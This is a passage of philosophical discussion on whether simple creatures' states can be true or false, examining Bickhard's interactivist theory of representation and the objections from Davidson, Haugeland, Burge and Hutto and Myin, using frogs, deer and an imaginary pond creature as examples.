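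Bickhard's requirement also seems to exclude the colour case. If a creature could never find out that its experiences of red were false, they would not represent anything as red for that creature. Bickhard could say that they represent what will happen if the creature picks the fruit, in which case they are usually true. Mendelovici starts instead from familiar examples of representation, such as seeing a cup on a table. A person who looks at a tomato seems to see a colour on its surface, whatever use the experience may have, so Mendelovici has a reason to say that human colour experience represents more than what the fruit is good for. The same case is harder to make for a frog, because nobody knows what a fly looks like to a frog.

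*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, challenges the requirement without supposing that colours are unreal. It argues that the requirement is unmotivated and too strong, and that theories committed to it can't accommodate the representations researchers propose to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after someone has measured them. The person can detect the error with a ruler, but her visual system may be unable to. A defender of Bickhard could say that the requirement applies to the whole person, but an animal that saw the lines the same way would have no ruler, and it would be odd to conclude that the lines didn't look unequal to it.

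According to *Representationalism and Rationality*, if Fodor is right about frogs, they may be unable to detect failure when they snap at the wrong things. On a strict reading, Bickhard's requirement would also mean that a frog that could never learn from swallowing pellets has no false state when it snaps at one, because the state represents nothing for the frog. If another frog could learn from pellets but was otherwise identical, the same kind of neural firing might make both frogs snap at their first pellet, but only the frog that could learn would have misrepresented it.

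Bickhard can accept this result, since the frogs differ in how they work now and not only in their histories. But they seem to differ in what they can do about a mistake, not in whether they made one. His requirement is therefore more convincing as a condition for registering error than as a condition for having content at all. Dretske's and Millikan's theories can still provide truth conditions without an interpreter, to the extent they could before, but they don't explain how an agent could register that a state was false. Bickhard requires only that failure be able to change what the agent does, not that the agent understand error.

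## Bickhard's account of expected outcomes as claims about the world, 1980 to 2025

An agent that can't compare its states with the world may still be able to compare what it expected with what it got. Bickhard has built a theory of representation on that comparison, starting with his 1980 book *Cognition, Convention, and Communication*. On this theory, representation began as part of how animals solved the problem of choosing what to do next. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard describes a frog that could flick its tongue at either of two flies or at a worm, but that also has reason to jump into the water because of a hawk's shadow. To choose, the frog needs some inner record of what it can do now and where each action is likely to lead.

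Bickhard calls the entries in this record interactive indications. Each is an inner pointer to an action now available, together with the inner outcome expected of that action. Unlike an indication in Dretske's sense, it doesn't have to correlate with flies or worms. It can still be wrong, and the frog can find this out by acting.

### A creature with two actions

An imaginary pond creature, much simpler than a frog, is enough to show how the theory works. The creature has a feeler and can do two things, bite and back away. Two of its inner states matter here: FED, which comes on when juice reaches its gut, and CLEAR, which comes on when nothing is touching the feeler. An encounter has five steps:

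1. The creature presses its feeler against whatever it has met. If the thing gives way, the press ends in inner state A, and if the thing resists, the press ends in state B.
2. State A switches on two pointers, one to biting and one to backing away. State B switches on only the pointer to backing away. Evolution or learning may have set up these connections.
3. The pointer to biting has a link to FED, and the pointer to backing away has a link to CLEAR. These are the expected outcomes.
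4. The creature selects an action. If its gut is empty, it takes any available action with a link to FED, so after state A it bites.
5. Within a few seconds, the expected state either comes on or doesn't.

When the pointer to biting is on, the creature in effect treats its surroundings as a place where biting will lead to FED. Bickhard calls this implicit predication because it attributes something to the environment without spelling it out. The predication is true if and only if the surroundings have some set of properties sufficient for a bite by this creature, now, to end in FED. A juicy grub meets this condition, but a wad of wet weed doesn't, even though it is soft enough to produce state A.

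| Thing touched | State after pressing | Action | Expected outcome | Result | Implicit predication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juicy grub | A | Bite | FED | FED comes on | True |
| Wad of weed | A | Bite | FED | FED stays off | False |
| Pebble | B | Back away | CLEAR | CLEAR comes on | True |
| Sticky burr | B | Back away | CLEAR | CLEAR stays off | False |

Suppose the creature also has a circuit that fires whenever a bite ends with FED still off. After the creature bites the weed, this circuit could switch off the pointer to biting, leaving backing away as the only option. It could also weaken the connection between state A and biting, so the creature bites soft things less readily in future. Either way, a failed expectation changes what the creature does, and no observer has to compare the weed with a grub. The circuit doesn't identify what was wrong with the weed, or even whether the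 weed caused the failure. A creature would need more machinery to trace a failure to its source.

Bickhard avoids circularity by making every expected outcome an inner state of the agent. If the outcome were a grub in the stomach, the creature would already have to represent it, and the theory would be explaining representation by means of representation. A pointer can lead to an inner state without describing it, much as one line of a computer program can send the machine to another line. Likewise, the pointer to biting leads to the part of the creature that does the biting and needn't specify any particular bite. Selection depends only on which pointers are on and what the creature currently lacks. Whether FED then comes on is a fact about the creature that can affect what happens in it next.

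### Contact and content

State A distinguishes soft things from hard ones, but it doesn't represent anything as soft. It only separates the environments in which the press would end in A from those in which it would end in B. Bickhard calls this contact with the environment, and contrasts it with content, which arises only when the state sets up an expectation that could fail. An agent needs contact because expectations set up at random would rarely come true. But the contact only has to be reliable enough in fact, so the creature doesn't need to know what kind of thing produces state A.

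Bickhard thinks his rivals mistake contact with the world for content about it. On his account, the cells in a frog's eye that respond to small moving things sort the frog's surroundings as the creature's feeler does, but without acting on anything. Their firing has no content. It sets up an expectation about flicking the tongue and eating, and that expectation is what the frog represents.

This changes the disjunction problem. Flies and pellets both set off the firing, but the firing has no content, so we don't need to ask whether it means "fly" or "fly or pellet". The expectation does have content, and its cause doesn't determine what would fulfil it.

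Bickhard's theory also differs on when the frog is mistaken from theories that give its state the content "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing". When a healthy fly darts away from the frog's tongue, all three contents are true, but on Bickhard's theory the frog's state was false, because flicking its tongue in that environment would not end in eating. The pellet is a harder case, because the answer depends on which inner outcome the frog expected. If it expected only the feel of something in its mouth, the state was true, since a pellet provides that. If it expected a later signal from the gut, the state was false. In principle, a physiologist could settle this by finding which signal has to be missing before the frog changes its behavior.

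### How a condition can be presupposed but not represented

Blood can't carry oxygen around the body unless something pumps it, but nothing in the blood represents a pump. In Bickhard's terms, a process functionally presupposes whatever conditions it needs to do its work. He uses this idea to explain how an organ can have a function that it fails to perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because the rest of the body still presupposes a pump there.

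When the process is an action, some of the conditions it needs are outside the body. A bite can produce FED only if something juicy is within reach, so an indication that biting will produce FED presupposes that something juicy is there. These conditions must hold for the expectation to come true, but the creature has no list of them and no symbol for any of them.

Bickhard compares this with a kind of definition that the mathematician David Hilbert used for geometry in the late nineteenth century. Hilbert's axioms state how points and lines are related without explaining what either is, so anything related in those ways can count as points and lines. A simpler system might have just two axioms: any two points lie together on exactly one line, and any two lines share exactly one point. Three people who form three different committees of two satisfy both, with the people as points and the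 committees as lines. Philosophers call this implicit definition because the axioms pick out every arrangement that satisfies them without describing any particular one. Similarly, state A picks out the environments that would produce it, and an expectation picks out those in which it would come true.

A set of axioms can have many different models, and some philosophers regard this as a weakness of implicit definition. Bickhard considers the same openness a strength in representation. A grub, a ripe berry and a drop of syrup on a leaf might all meet the condition for biting, and a simple animal has no need to distinguish them. There is also no limit to what the condition includes. For example, the grub must not be frozen, sealed in plastic or about to be eaten by a fish. Bickhard thinks that the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of specifying everything relevant to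 the result of an action, comes from trying to write out such conditions explicitly.

Bickhard can therefore accept the kind of endless condition that Neander thought was a problem for Millikan, since the frog doesn't have to represent the condition's parts. But he then has to say that a frog snapping at an edible fly has a false state if a crow is about to eat the frog.

Implicit definition alone doesn't show that an internal state represents anything. A lock implicitly defines the keys that would open it, but nobody thinks the lock makes a claim about keys or is in error when the wrong key jams. Bickhard therefore needs to explain why an action that doesn't produce the expected outcome has failed, rather than just produced a different one.

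Bickhard uses implicit definition again to answer an old argument, usually attributed to David Hume, that no such explanation is possible because norms can't be derived from facts. The argument is that any new term in a conclusion must be defined using terms already in the premises. We can therefore replace the new term with its definition, so if the premises are purely factual, the conclusion is too. Bickhard replies that an implicitly defined term has no defining phrase that can replace it. One objection is that Beth's theorem shows implicit definitions are no more powerful than explicit ones in a standard form of logic. He answers that this doesn't hold in every logic, and that where it does, it concerns only which things a term applies to. He grants in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* that refuting Hume's argument would only remove an obstacle, and that he must still show how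 a norm arises.

### The flame, the bacterium and the frog

An atom will last for billions of years if nothing disturbs it, but a candle flame lasts only as long as fuel and oxygen keep reaching it. Physicists describe processes like the flame as far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Some rely entirely on outside help, like a reaction in a vat that continues only while pumps supply fresh chemicals. The flame, however, helps keep itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries off waste gases.

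Bickhard bases his account of function on this difference. Something serves a function for a process that is far from equilibrium if it helps that process continue. A candle flame's heat serves a function for the flame, whether or not anyone has ever observed one. Such functions are always relative to a particular system, so a parasite's heart serves a function for the parasite even though it may harm the host. These functions depend on what is happening now, so the accidental lion's organs have them from the start. On Bickhard's theory, the lion's states would have content too.

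A candle flame can do only one thing, so it has no other way to keep going when the wax runs out. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, an example he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar. When it is heading towards less, it tumbles, which is likely to leave it pointing in a new direction. It can thus keep itself going in changing conditions by changing what it does, which Bickhard calls recursive self-maintenance. This requires a way to tell the conditions apart and a switch between swimming and tumbling, both of which must stay fixed for long enough to control the swimming.

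Swimming helps the bacterium only in some surroundings, so whenever it swims, it presupposes that it is in surroundings of that kind. Bickhard regards this presupposition as a minimal form of representation that can already be true or false. But the bacterium may have no way of detecting that the presupposition is false. If an experimenter replaced the sugar with a chemical that had the same effect on its receptors but couldn't feed it, the bacterium would keep swimming towards the chemical as it starved. Its receptors trigger the swimming directly, and it has no separate expectation about what swimming will lead to.

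A frog with several possible targets can't rely on triggers alone. Its nervous system has to keep several actions available without starting any of them, and then select one. *The Whole Person* (Bickhard, 2025) is the most recent statement of this theory and includes it in an account of minds and persons that extends to emotion, language and ethics. In *Book review*, the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2025) quotes the book's version of the contrast, in which indications of possible actions replace the bacterium's triggers and a selection process starts the action. Lundh takes representation to begin here, with animals that can relate to possibilities as well as to what is there. This starting point is stricter than Bickhard's minimal representing and fits better with the requirement that an agent be able to detect its own errors.

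The book also describes representation as something an animal does. On this view, people engage in processes of representing rather than having mental representations. According to Lundh, an expectation could not be the expectation it is without its presuppositions, so no interpreter has to supply them. But the environment may or may not be as the expectation presupposes, which makes error possible.

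### From single actions to blocks and numbers

Animals and people seem to represent much more than the action they could take next. Bickhard begins his explanation with the fact that one action can make another possible. Opening the fridge door lets someone get a drink, and a frog that shifts slightly to the left may bring a fly within range. Expectations can therefore chain and branch, and a complex animal has a large web of them that it has to keep updating as things change.

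A child's toy block corresponds to one part of this web. The child can look at the block, turn it over, chew it or drop it, and each of these leaves the others available, perhaps after intermediate steps such as turning the block to see its back. The whole set of possibilities also survives many other changes, though not burning or crushing the block. If the child puts the block in the toy box and leaves the room, all of the possibilities can be recovered by coming back and opening the box. Bickhard, who borrows this account from Piaget, holds that representing the block consists in having such a stable, connected set of expectations.

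A glance can set up all of these expectations, most of which the child will never test. If the object is only a picture of a block, it may look as expected at first, but an attempt to pick it up won't go as expected. The child can therefore discover the error in several ways, which makes the content more like "there is a block here" than "this action will work".

Bickhard treats simple visual qualities in the same way. For him, seeing a line as straight means expecting that the pattern of activity in the retina would stay the same if one's gaze moved along the line. Seeing a spot as red means expecting that the pattern would change in a certain regular way as the gaze moved around the spot, since the receptors most sensitive to red are unevenly spread across the retina. Such an expectation can be true even if nothing in the world is coloured, which gives Bickhard a further reply to Mendelovici's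 colour example. However, the expectation still leaves out the colour that a tomato seems to have on its surface.

Numbers are harder for this account to explain, because a number is not a physical object that anyone can handle. Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before giving up. Trying three times is a property of the system's own activity, and the system can't represent that property because it interacts only with its environment. A second system that interacted with the first could sort the first system's activities by how many tries they involved and form expectations about them. A third system could do the same for the second, and so on.

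This shows where representations of number might come from, but leaves much unexplained. In the block example, it is clear which expectations would fail if there were no block. The second system would need comparable expectations, such as that the first will give up after one more try. The account would also have to connect three tries with three apples, presumably through a procedure for dealing with the apples one by one. Bickhard offers the block and number examples as indications of what the theory might achieve, and acknowledges that they are only a beginning.

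### An inner outcome and the world outside

The pond creature checks only whether the inner state FED has come on, not whether it has eaten a grub. Bickhard has to make the expected outcome an inner state to avoid circularity, but this raises the question of whether the expectation is about the world at all.

Bickhard can reply that the outcome is inside the creature but the truth condition isn't, since whether biting will lead to the internal outcome FED depends on what there is to bite. This is a good reply, but Bickhard describes the truth condition in two ways that can conflict. In one, the content is the conditions that make an action appropriate, meaning likely to help the agent persist. In the other, the content is false if the action doesn't proceed as indicated.

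Suppose the creature bites a berry whose juice switches on FED but contains no nourishment. The expectation was true if the standard is whether the expected outcome occurred, but false if the standard is whether the bite helped the creature persist. If the expected outcome determines the content, the creature can detect its errors, but the content is little more than "biting will switch on FED", which an experimenter could make true with an electrode. If persistence determines the content, the content concerns nourishment, but the creature can't tell that it was wrong, just as a bee that follows a false dance never finds out.

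A more complex creature might also expect FED to be followed by several hours of normal energy, and this second expectation would fail after it ate the berry. Each further expectation brings the internal check closer to what survival requires, but none guarantees a match. Bickhard can accept this because he asks only that an agent be able to detect some of its errors. But it means an agent can only ever discover part of what must be true for its actions to benefit it.

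Gładziejewski (2016), in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, objects that the theory adds nothing by calling these conditions content. He applies a test from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks whether something scientists call a representation actually functions as one. The firing pin of a gun, for example, moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger and has the function of setting off the round, but it doesn't represent that someone has pulled the trigger. Gładziejewski argues that the same is true of interactive indications. They can lead to actions, and those actions succeed only in certain conditions, but saying that the indications also represent those conditions, even implicitly, explains nothing further about what the animal does.

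Gładziejewski also offers a counterexample, a simulated agent that the cognitive scientist Randall Beer described in 2003. The agent moves from side to side as objects fall towards it, and has evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. As an object falls, patterns of activity in the agent's small neural network compete, and the agent seems to change its decision several times before committing. Beer found nothing in the network that worked like a representation. Yet the competing patterns come before the action, can lead to it, and have conditions of success, so they seem to count as representations under Bickhard's theory.

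Bickhard would probably accept the result, since he maintains that any model of an agent that selects its actions will include at least a primitive form of representation, even if the model's author argues otherwise. This is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who wants to know what the word "representation" explains in such a model. A stronger reply would be to make expected outcomes a requirement for representation. Gładziejewski mentions them only in a footnote, as something Bickhard sometimes adds, and nothing in his description of Beer's agent suggests that it compares an expected result with an actual one. An agent that does make the comparison differs from a firing pin, which does nothing differently after a misfire. But with this requirement, Bickhard would have to stop counting the bacterium as a minimal case.

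Even then, a critic could explain why the pond creature backed away from the weed by saying only that FED didn't come on. The truth condition becomes useful when we ask why this keeps happening with weed and not with grubs, because the answer has to mention what the world must be like for the expectation to be true. Gładziejewski would also require a representation to correspond to what it represents. Bickhard would presumably count such a correspondence as contact.

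Sympathetic readers have also concluded that the simplest representations have very little content. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, argues that a minimal interactive representation has no object for the system that uses it. An observer divides the bacterium's surroundings into sugar, water and other things, but the bacterium doesn't need to. Objects come later, in systems that can detect what stays constant as they update their expectations. If this is right, a simple creature that makes an error is wrong about its situation, and it is misleading to say that it is wrong about the weed, because only an observer would single out the weed.

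### Lucky outcomes

Suppose a frog lunges at a pellet and catches a fly behind it. If the frog's state represented the pellet as food, the state was false and the frog was lucky. On Bickhard's theory, the frog expected that flicking its tongue in that direction would end in eating, and it did, so the state was true. An expectation this simple is true whenever the action succeeds, so the frog can't succeed by luck while its expectation is false.

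The more an agent expects of an object, the more room there is for the expectations it tests to be met by luck. A child who mistakes a cube of soap for a toy block may turn it over, stack it and put it in the box, all with the expected results. The child has still represented it wrongly, because chewing it or dropping it in the bath would not go as expected. So the child can get the expected results many times without coming across the error.

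A laboratory result raises a similar problem for a related theory, which holds that a representation is whatever an agent standardly uses to guide its actions towards a thing. The Titchener illusion makes two equal discs look different in size by surrounding one with large circles and the other with small ones. People who misjudged the discs could still pick them up successfully, and a critic named Roberts concluded that a representation can be wrong without any action failing. *Affordances and Intentionality* replies that the participants performed two actions guided by two representations. They first chose which disc to pick up, guided by a representation that was wrong, and then grasped it, guided by a different representation. Bickhard could make the same reply, but he would need a way to decide how many expectations were involved that didn't rely on counting the successes and failures.

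Luck is also a problem for Bickhard's account of function. If a frog stumbles and a snake misses it as a result, the stumble has helped the frog survive and seems to have served a function for it. Bickhard acknowledges that such accidental contributions are an interesting challenge, but leaves them for another work.

### Persistence as a standard of truth

An expectation can come true even when acting on it harms the agent. A smoker who expects a cigarette to be calming may be right every time, though smoking may also shorten the smoker's life. If an expectation were true only when acting on it helped the agent to persist, the smoker's expectation would be false, which is hard to believe. Similarly, Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die, but it would be strange to call a salmon's expectation of reaching the spawning ground false because the salmon died after getting there.

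Vehkavaara's answer to the salmon example is that a lineage fits the idea of a self-maintaining living system better than a single organism does, and spawning helps the lineage continue. But Bickhard wanted a norm that belongs to the agent itself. If the norm belongs to the lineage, the salmon is again subject to a standard that comes from something larger and older than itself, as in Millikan's theory. *Interactively Open Autonomy Unifies Two Approaches to Function* goes further in this direction, proposing in its abstract to reconcile functions that come from selection with functions that depend on how an organism works now.

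Vehkavaara also suggests a way to keep Bickhard's theory without making survival the test of every expectation. He separates what a representation is from where its norm comes from. An interactive representation needs some goal, but the goal needn't be survival or even belong to the system. A thermostat, for example, serves a goal that people gave it. Parts of an organism may also develop goals of their own, and these can conflict with the survival of the whole, as in cancer.

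On this view, persistence explains why a living thing has anything at stake, and an expectation is true if the expected outcome occurs. The smoker's expectation was therefore true, even though smoking is bad for the smoker. This seems the most defensible version of the theory, but it gives up part of what Bickhard wanted, because the norm that makes an expectation true or false is no longer simply staying alive.

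Lundh's main criticism is about feeling, which is another sense in which something can matter to an agent. Bickhard describes experience as a flow of anticipation, and holds that its felt qualities become explicit only when someone reflects on it. Lundh infers that only animals capable of reflection would have feelings, which he considers far too restrictive, and he regrets that the book says so little about what it is like to be an embodied creature. His criticism doesn't affect the mechanism for registering error, which would work the same way in a creature that felt nothing. But when Bickhard writes that an expectation has been falsified for the organism, he means that its failure can affect what the organism does next, which won't be enough for anyone who thinks a perspective requires feeling.

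On Bickhard's theory, an expectation is true if the action would lead to the expected outcome. That is a fact about the agent and its surroundings, so it doesn't depend on an interpreter. The theory also does more than any of its rivals to explain how an agent can register its own error, provided that the agent has expected outcomes and isn't just triggered into action like the bacterium. The agent registers the absence of an expected inner state, which is good but fallible evidence about the world. The basic theory doesn't give the agent an understanding of error. Bickhard's higher levels might eventually do so, if one part of a mind could represent that another part's expectations had failed. The pond creature has no such level, though it can still stop biting weed.

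## Whether failure in action amounts to falsehood, from Davidson in 1975 to the hard problem of content

When Bickhard's pond creature bites a wad of weed and FED stays off, something has gone wrong for the creature, and it may bite soft things less readily afterwards. Several philosophers would accept this and still deny that any of the creature's states was false, because they think an action can fail without the animal having taken the world to be a certain way.

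### Davidson on surprise

Without communication with other people, Davidson writes in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, we would have nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that a creature without this idea has no beliefs at all. The argument in *Rational Animals* has two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
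2. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.

If both are right, animals without language have no beliefs. Davidson thinks they have no desires or intentions either, because these depend on beliefs.

Davidson supports the first step with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must do more than stop believing in the coin. He must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and so think that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which he couldn't have without the concept of belief. Davidson claims that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires without ever being open to surprises of this kind, not that people reflect like this whenever they believe something.

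The second step starts from the premise that a belief can be true or false. Anyone with the concept of belief therefore has the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what they believe. Davidson thinks this idea comes from talking with others about a shared world. He gives the analogy of a person bolted to the ground, who could tell an object's direction but not its distance. To find the distance, the person would need a second vantage point, and Davidson thinks another speaker provides something similar. He admits he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to acquire the idea of an independent reality.

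On this view, a creature can tell colours and shapes apart, learn, and respond to new things as it did to old ones without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. Cott's toads stopped eating bees, but Davidson would not say that they concluded they had been wrong about bees.

The main objection is that Davidson's standard for belief is too demanding for animals. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. In a demanding sense, it includes the ability to attribute a false belief to someone else, which many psychologists think children acquire at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, but then the concept doesn't require language,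 so one of Davidson's steps is false either way.

In a weaker sense, to have the concept of belief is just to grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies argues that infants show this grasp when they are surprised. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then placed a second toy there as they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

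Davidson could answer that these infants were startled rather than surprised, a distinction he draws himself. The looking times show only that something in the infants registered a mismatch, as a circuit in the pond creature does. But this answer weakens his first step, because if surprise requires thinking that one's earlier belief was false, we need a reason to suppose that every creature with beliefs can be surprised. The coin example doesn't give us one, since it concerns an adult who plainly can be. The objection therefore succeeds against the first step, and the two-year-old is better evidence for it than the infants are.

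Couto (2022) reads Davidson more charitably, as arguing only that we could never confirm that an animal without language thinks. This reading fits another of Davidson's examples, taken from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves unseen up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and nothing the dog does seems to settle this. However, in *Rational Animals* Davidson says that a creature without language can't have a thought, which goes further than scepticism. The example supports a weaker conclusion, that the exact content of the dog's belief may be indeterminate, as it may be with the frog.

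Davidson holds that an agent must understand what error is to have any thought that could be true or false. Dretske, Millikan and Bickhard assign truth conditions to much simpler states, and Davidson's argument about beliefs doesn't show that these states have none. Davidson might compare the frog to a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knew no better could reasonably explain the missile's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, but its designers' beliefs and desires explain them better. Nobody designed the frog, so no designer's beliefs and desires can explain its movements, and Davidson grants that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

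### Haugeland's butterflies

In 1998 John Haugeland distinguished between working properly as a carrier of information and getting things right. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2021) describes his example. Some birds live among butterflies, a few kinds of which are poisonous, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds have evolved a detector for yellow that stops them from attacking. Because of a limitation in its design, an unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, so all normal birds of the species leave striped butterflies alone, even though these are generally edible.

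Haugeland thinks biology gives us no grounds for saying that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. A single bird can be defective compared with the rest of its species, but there is no similar standard by which the whole species could be wrong. Natural selection has produced a detector that responds to yellow and to these stripes, and we can say at most that its design is imperfect.

Haugeland thinks that to get things right or wrong, an agent must also be committed to certain standards for objects. It must expect a thing to have features that fit together and to change only in regular ways, so that it can recognise the thing again. One sign of such a commitment is having several tests for the same property. The birds have only their detector, but a person can judge a butterfly's colour by glancing at it, measuring it with a colorimeter, analysing it chemically or holding it next to something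 else. If the butterfly looks yellow but the colorimeter gives a different result, someone committed to its having one colour can't accept both findings and has a reason to look for a mistake.

Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland says very little about what commitment is, so for all he has shown, it could itself depend on functions, including those that arise through learning or cultural evolution. They are right, but they establish only a possibility, because they don't describe any function that would amount to commitment.

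Millikan's theory provides a more direct reply to Haugeland. Leaving a butterfly alone helped earlier birds only if the butterfly was poisonous, so on this theory the birds' state means roughly "poisonous" and is false of every edible striped butterfly. The whole species can be wrong about these butterflies for as long as it exists. Haugeland assumes instead that the state can mean only what regularly sets it off in normal birds, the assumption that led to the disjunction problem. He could object that Millikan's theory makes the birds wrong about poison and not about colour. Neander's theory might allow an error about colour, since selection presumably favoured the detector for responding to yellow and not to stripes.

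The example therefore doesn't rule out that functions can make a state false. Haugeland is right that none of these theories requires an animal to hold objects to a standard. An agent that did so would come close to understanding error, and its different tests could also help it register particular errors. Some defenders of teleosemantics have developed this second idea into checks for coherence. But teleosemantics is meant to explain only how a state has a truth condition, while Haugeland is asking what it takes for an agent to care whether that condition holds.

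### Burge and the nervous deer

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that accuracy and biological success are different standards, and he uses prey animals to make the case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deer hears 100 rustles in the undergrowth and a predator makes one of them. Running away always works, but it lowers the deer's fitness by one unit. Staying put lowers its fitness by 200 units if there is a predator and has no effect if there isn't.

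| | Nervous deer | Calm deer |
|---|---|---|
| Response to each rustle | Takes it for a predator and runs | Takes it for the wind and stays |
| True states | 1 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
| Total cost | 100 | 200 |

The nervous deer does better even though it is almost always wrong. In general, running is worthwhile if the probability of a predator is greater than the fitness lost by running divided by the fitness lost by being caught, which here is 1/200. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira 2023) quotes a passage in which Burge concludes that a state can be inaccurate without any biological function having failed. The nervous deer's alarm did what selection preserved it for doing. If Burge is right, an account of biological functions doesn't yet explain accuracy.

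Millikan can treat the deer's alarm like the vervets' eagle calls and say that it means there is a predator, so 99 of the 100 alarms were false. Burge might insist that the alarm's function is to keep the deer safe without too much wasted effort, and that it performed this function throughout. That fairly describes the general policy of running at every rustle, but each needless run still failed to save the deer from anything, and Millikan bases falsehood on this kind of failure. Her answer is good because Burge's example shows only that a false state can be useful, which her theory already implies, and not that truth conditions can't come from functions.

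The example is more awkward for Bickhard. Suppose the deer expects that running will end in an inner state of calm. It runs from the wind and becomes calm, so its expectation comes true, just as it would have if there had been a predator. If this is all the deer expected, its state was true on Bickhard's theory. If the state did represent a predator, running away made the error almost impossible to discover, because the deer would have had to stay to find out that nothing was there. The animals that make this mistake most often then have the least chance to discover it, and success in action is poor evidence of truth.

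Burge also objects that calling a simple sensory state accurate or inaccurate often explains nothing. A biologist can describe what a magnetic bacterium responds to and how the response benefits it without mentioning accuracy. Burge calls this kind of response registering information, and thinks that genuine perception requires perceptual constancies, which are capacities to track the same property as the stimulation changes. For example, an animal with size constancy can see that an approaching deer stays the same size, even though the deer's image in its eye grows.

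De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge about bacteria, but argues that accuracy can't be separated from fitness in animals that do perceive. A tiger stalking a deer has to track the deer's position as both animals move and the light changes. Only about one hunt in five succeeds, but de Sá Pereira thinks hardly any would if the tiger didn't perceive its prey accurately. This is plausible, and if it's right, selection would favour accurate perception. But in many failed hunts, the tiger saw the deer perfectly well. Burge can therefore accept that accuracy makes success more likely, while holding that the two are different.

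Mann and Pain complain that Burge never specifies what a truth condition involves beyond what Millikan provides. This is a little unfair, because Burge's appeal to constancy is a definite proposal about which states have accuracy conditions, though it doesn't explain what it is to have them. Unlike Davidson, Burge is asking about truth conditions that need no interpreter. He accepts that many animals have states with such conditions but doubts that biology can explain them in terms of functions. He may be right that some theorists find representation in too many places, but that is a reason to restrict teleosemantics rather than abandon it.

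### Hutto and Myin's hard problem

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are enactivists, who explain cognition in terms of how organisms engage with their surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that simple minds have no content. They begin with the notion of information that science can use, on which one state of affairs carries information about another if the two "covary lawfully, or reliably enough" (quoted in Salis 2022, *The given and the hard problem of content*). Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. But content can be true, refer to things and imply other contents, and covariance has none of these properties. Hutto and Myin call the task of explaining content in scientifically acceptable terms the hard problem of content.

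They don't think adding functions solves the problem. A state may have been selected because it covaries with flies and makes the frog snap, but in their view this gives it only the function of guiding the frog's responses to flies, not the function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". They conclude that content began with language and the social practice of making claims.

On their view, the frog's snap is still directed at flies. In their 2017 book, quoted in São Paulo's *Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (2026), they say that an organism's history sets a norm for what it targets. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore missed its proper target. But it hasn't represented the pellet as a fly, just as a badly thrown dart isn't a false statement about the dartboard.

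Salis connects this with an older argument by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A parrot can learn to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, but it doesn't judge that the thing is red, because it doesn't know what follows from being red. Similarly, a chimpanzee looking at a pineapple is in a state directed at the pineapple, but on Sellars's view it can't judge that there is a pineapple there unless it can give reasons. This argument clarifies what Hutto and Myin think is missing, and it is close to what Davidson requires. But someone who attributes a truth condition to the frog's state can agree that frogs don't make judgements.

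Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that philosophers solved the problem decades ago. He agrees that covariance isn't content, since smoke and fire covary with each other, but one thing can represent another without being represented by it. But he denies that the leading theories ever equated the two. Dretske, for instance, also requires a function, which is why activity in the visual system can be false when someone hallucinates a figure. He adds that Bickhard's interactive indications have satisfaction conditions too.

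Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. Nobody has a complete scientific account of truth for natural languages either, yet Hutto and Myin accept that sentences can be true or false. If they denied this, they could not hold that their own theory is true. He thinks that if they can assume truth conditions for sentences before anyone has fully explained them, others can do the same for perception.

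Hutto answered a similar criticism in the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*. He wrote that if no serious theorist confuses covariance with content, that part of the book should be uncontroversial, but that covariance combined with selection isn't content either. He added that the book doesn't claim to refute representation conclusively, only that nobody can use content to rule out enactivism until there is a working theory of content. So the first part of Miłkowski's reply shows what Dretske's theory contains, but doesn't settle whether that is enough for content. The charge of a double standard is more effective. It shows that Hutto and Myin owe an account of linguistic content, but it doesn't show that frogs have content.

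In the same discussion, Buckner tried to reconstruct the argument against Dretske in several ways and found none that worked. He wrote that learning can select an inner state because of what it covaries with, and that nothing in that process presupposes content. One of the gaps he considered was intensionality, which is also where Mann and Pain locate the disagreement.

### Same man, different beliefs

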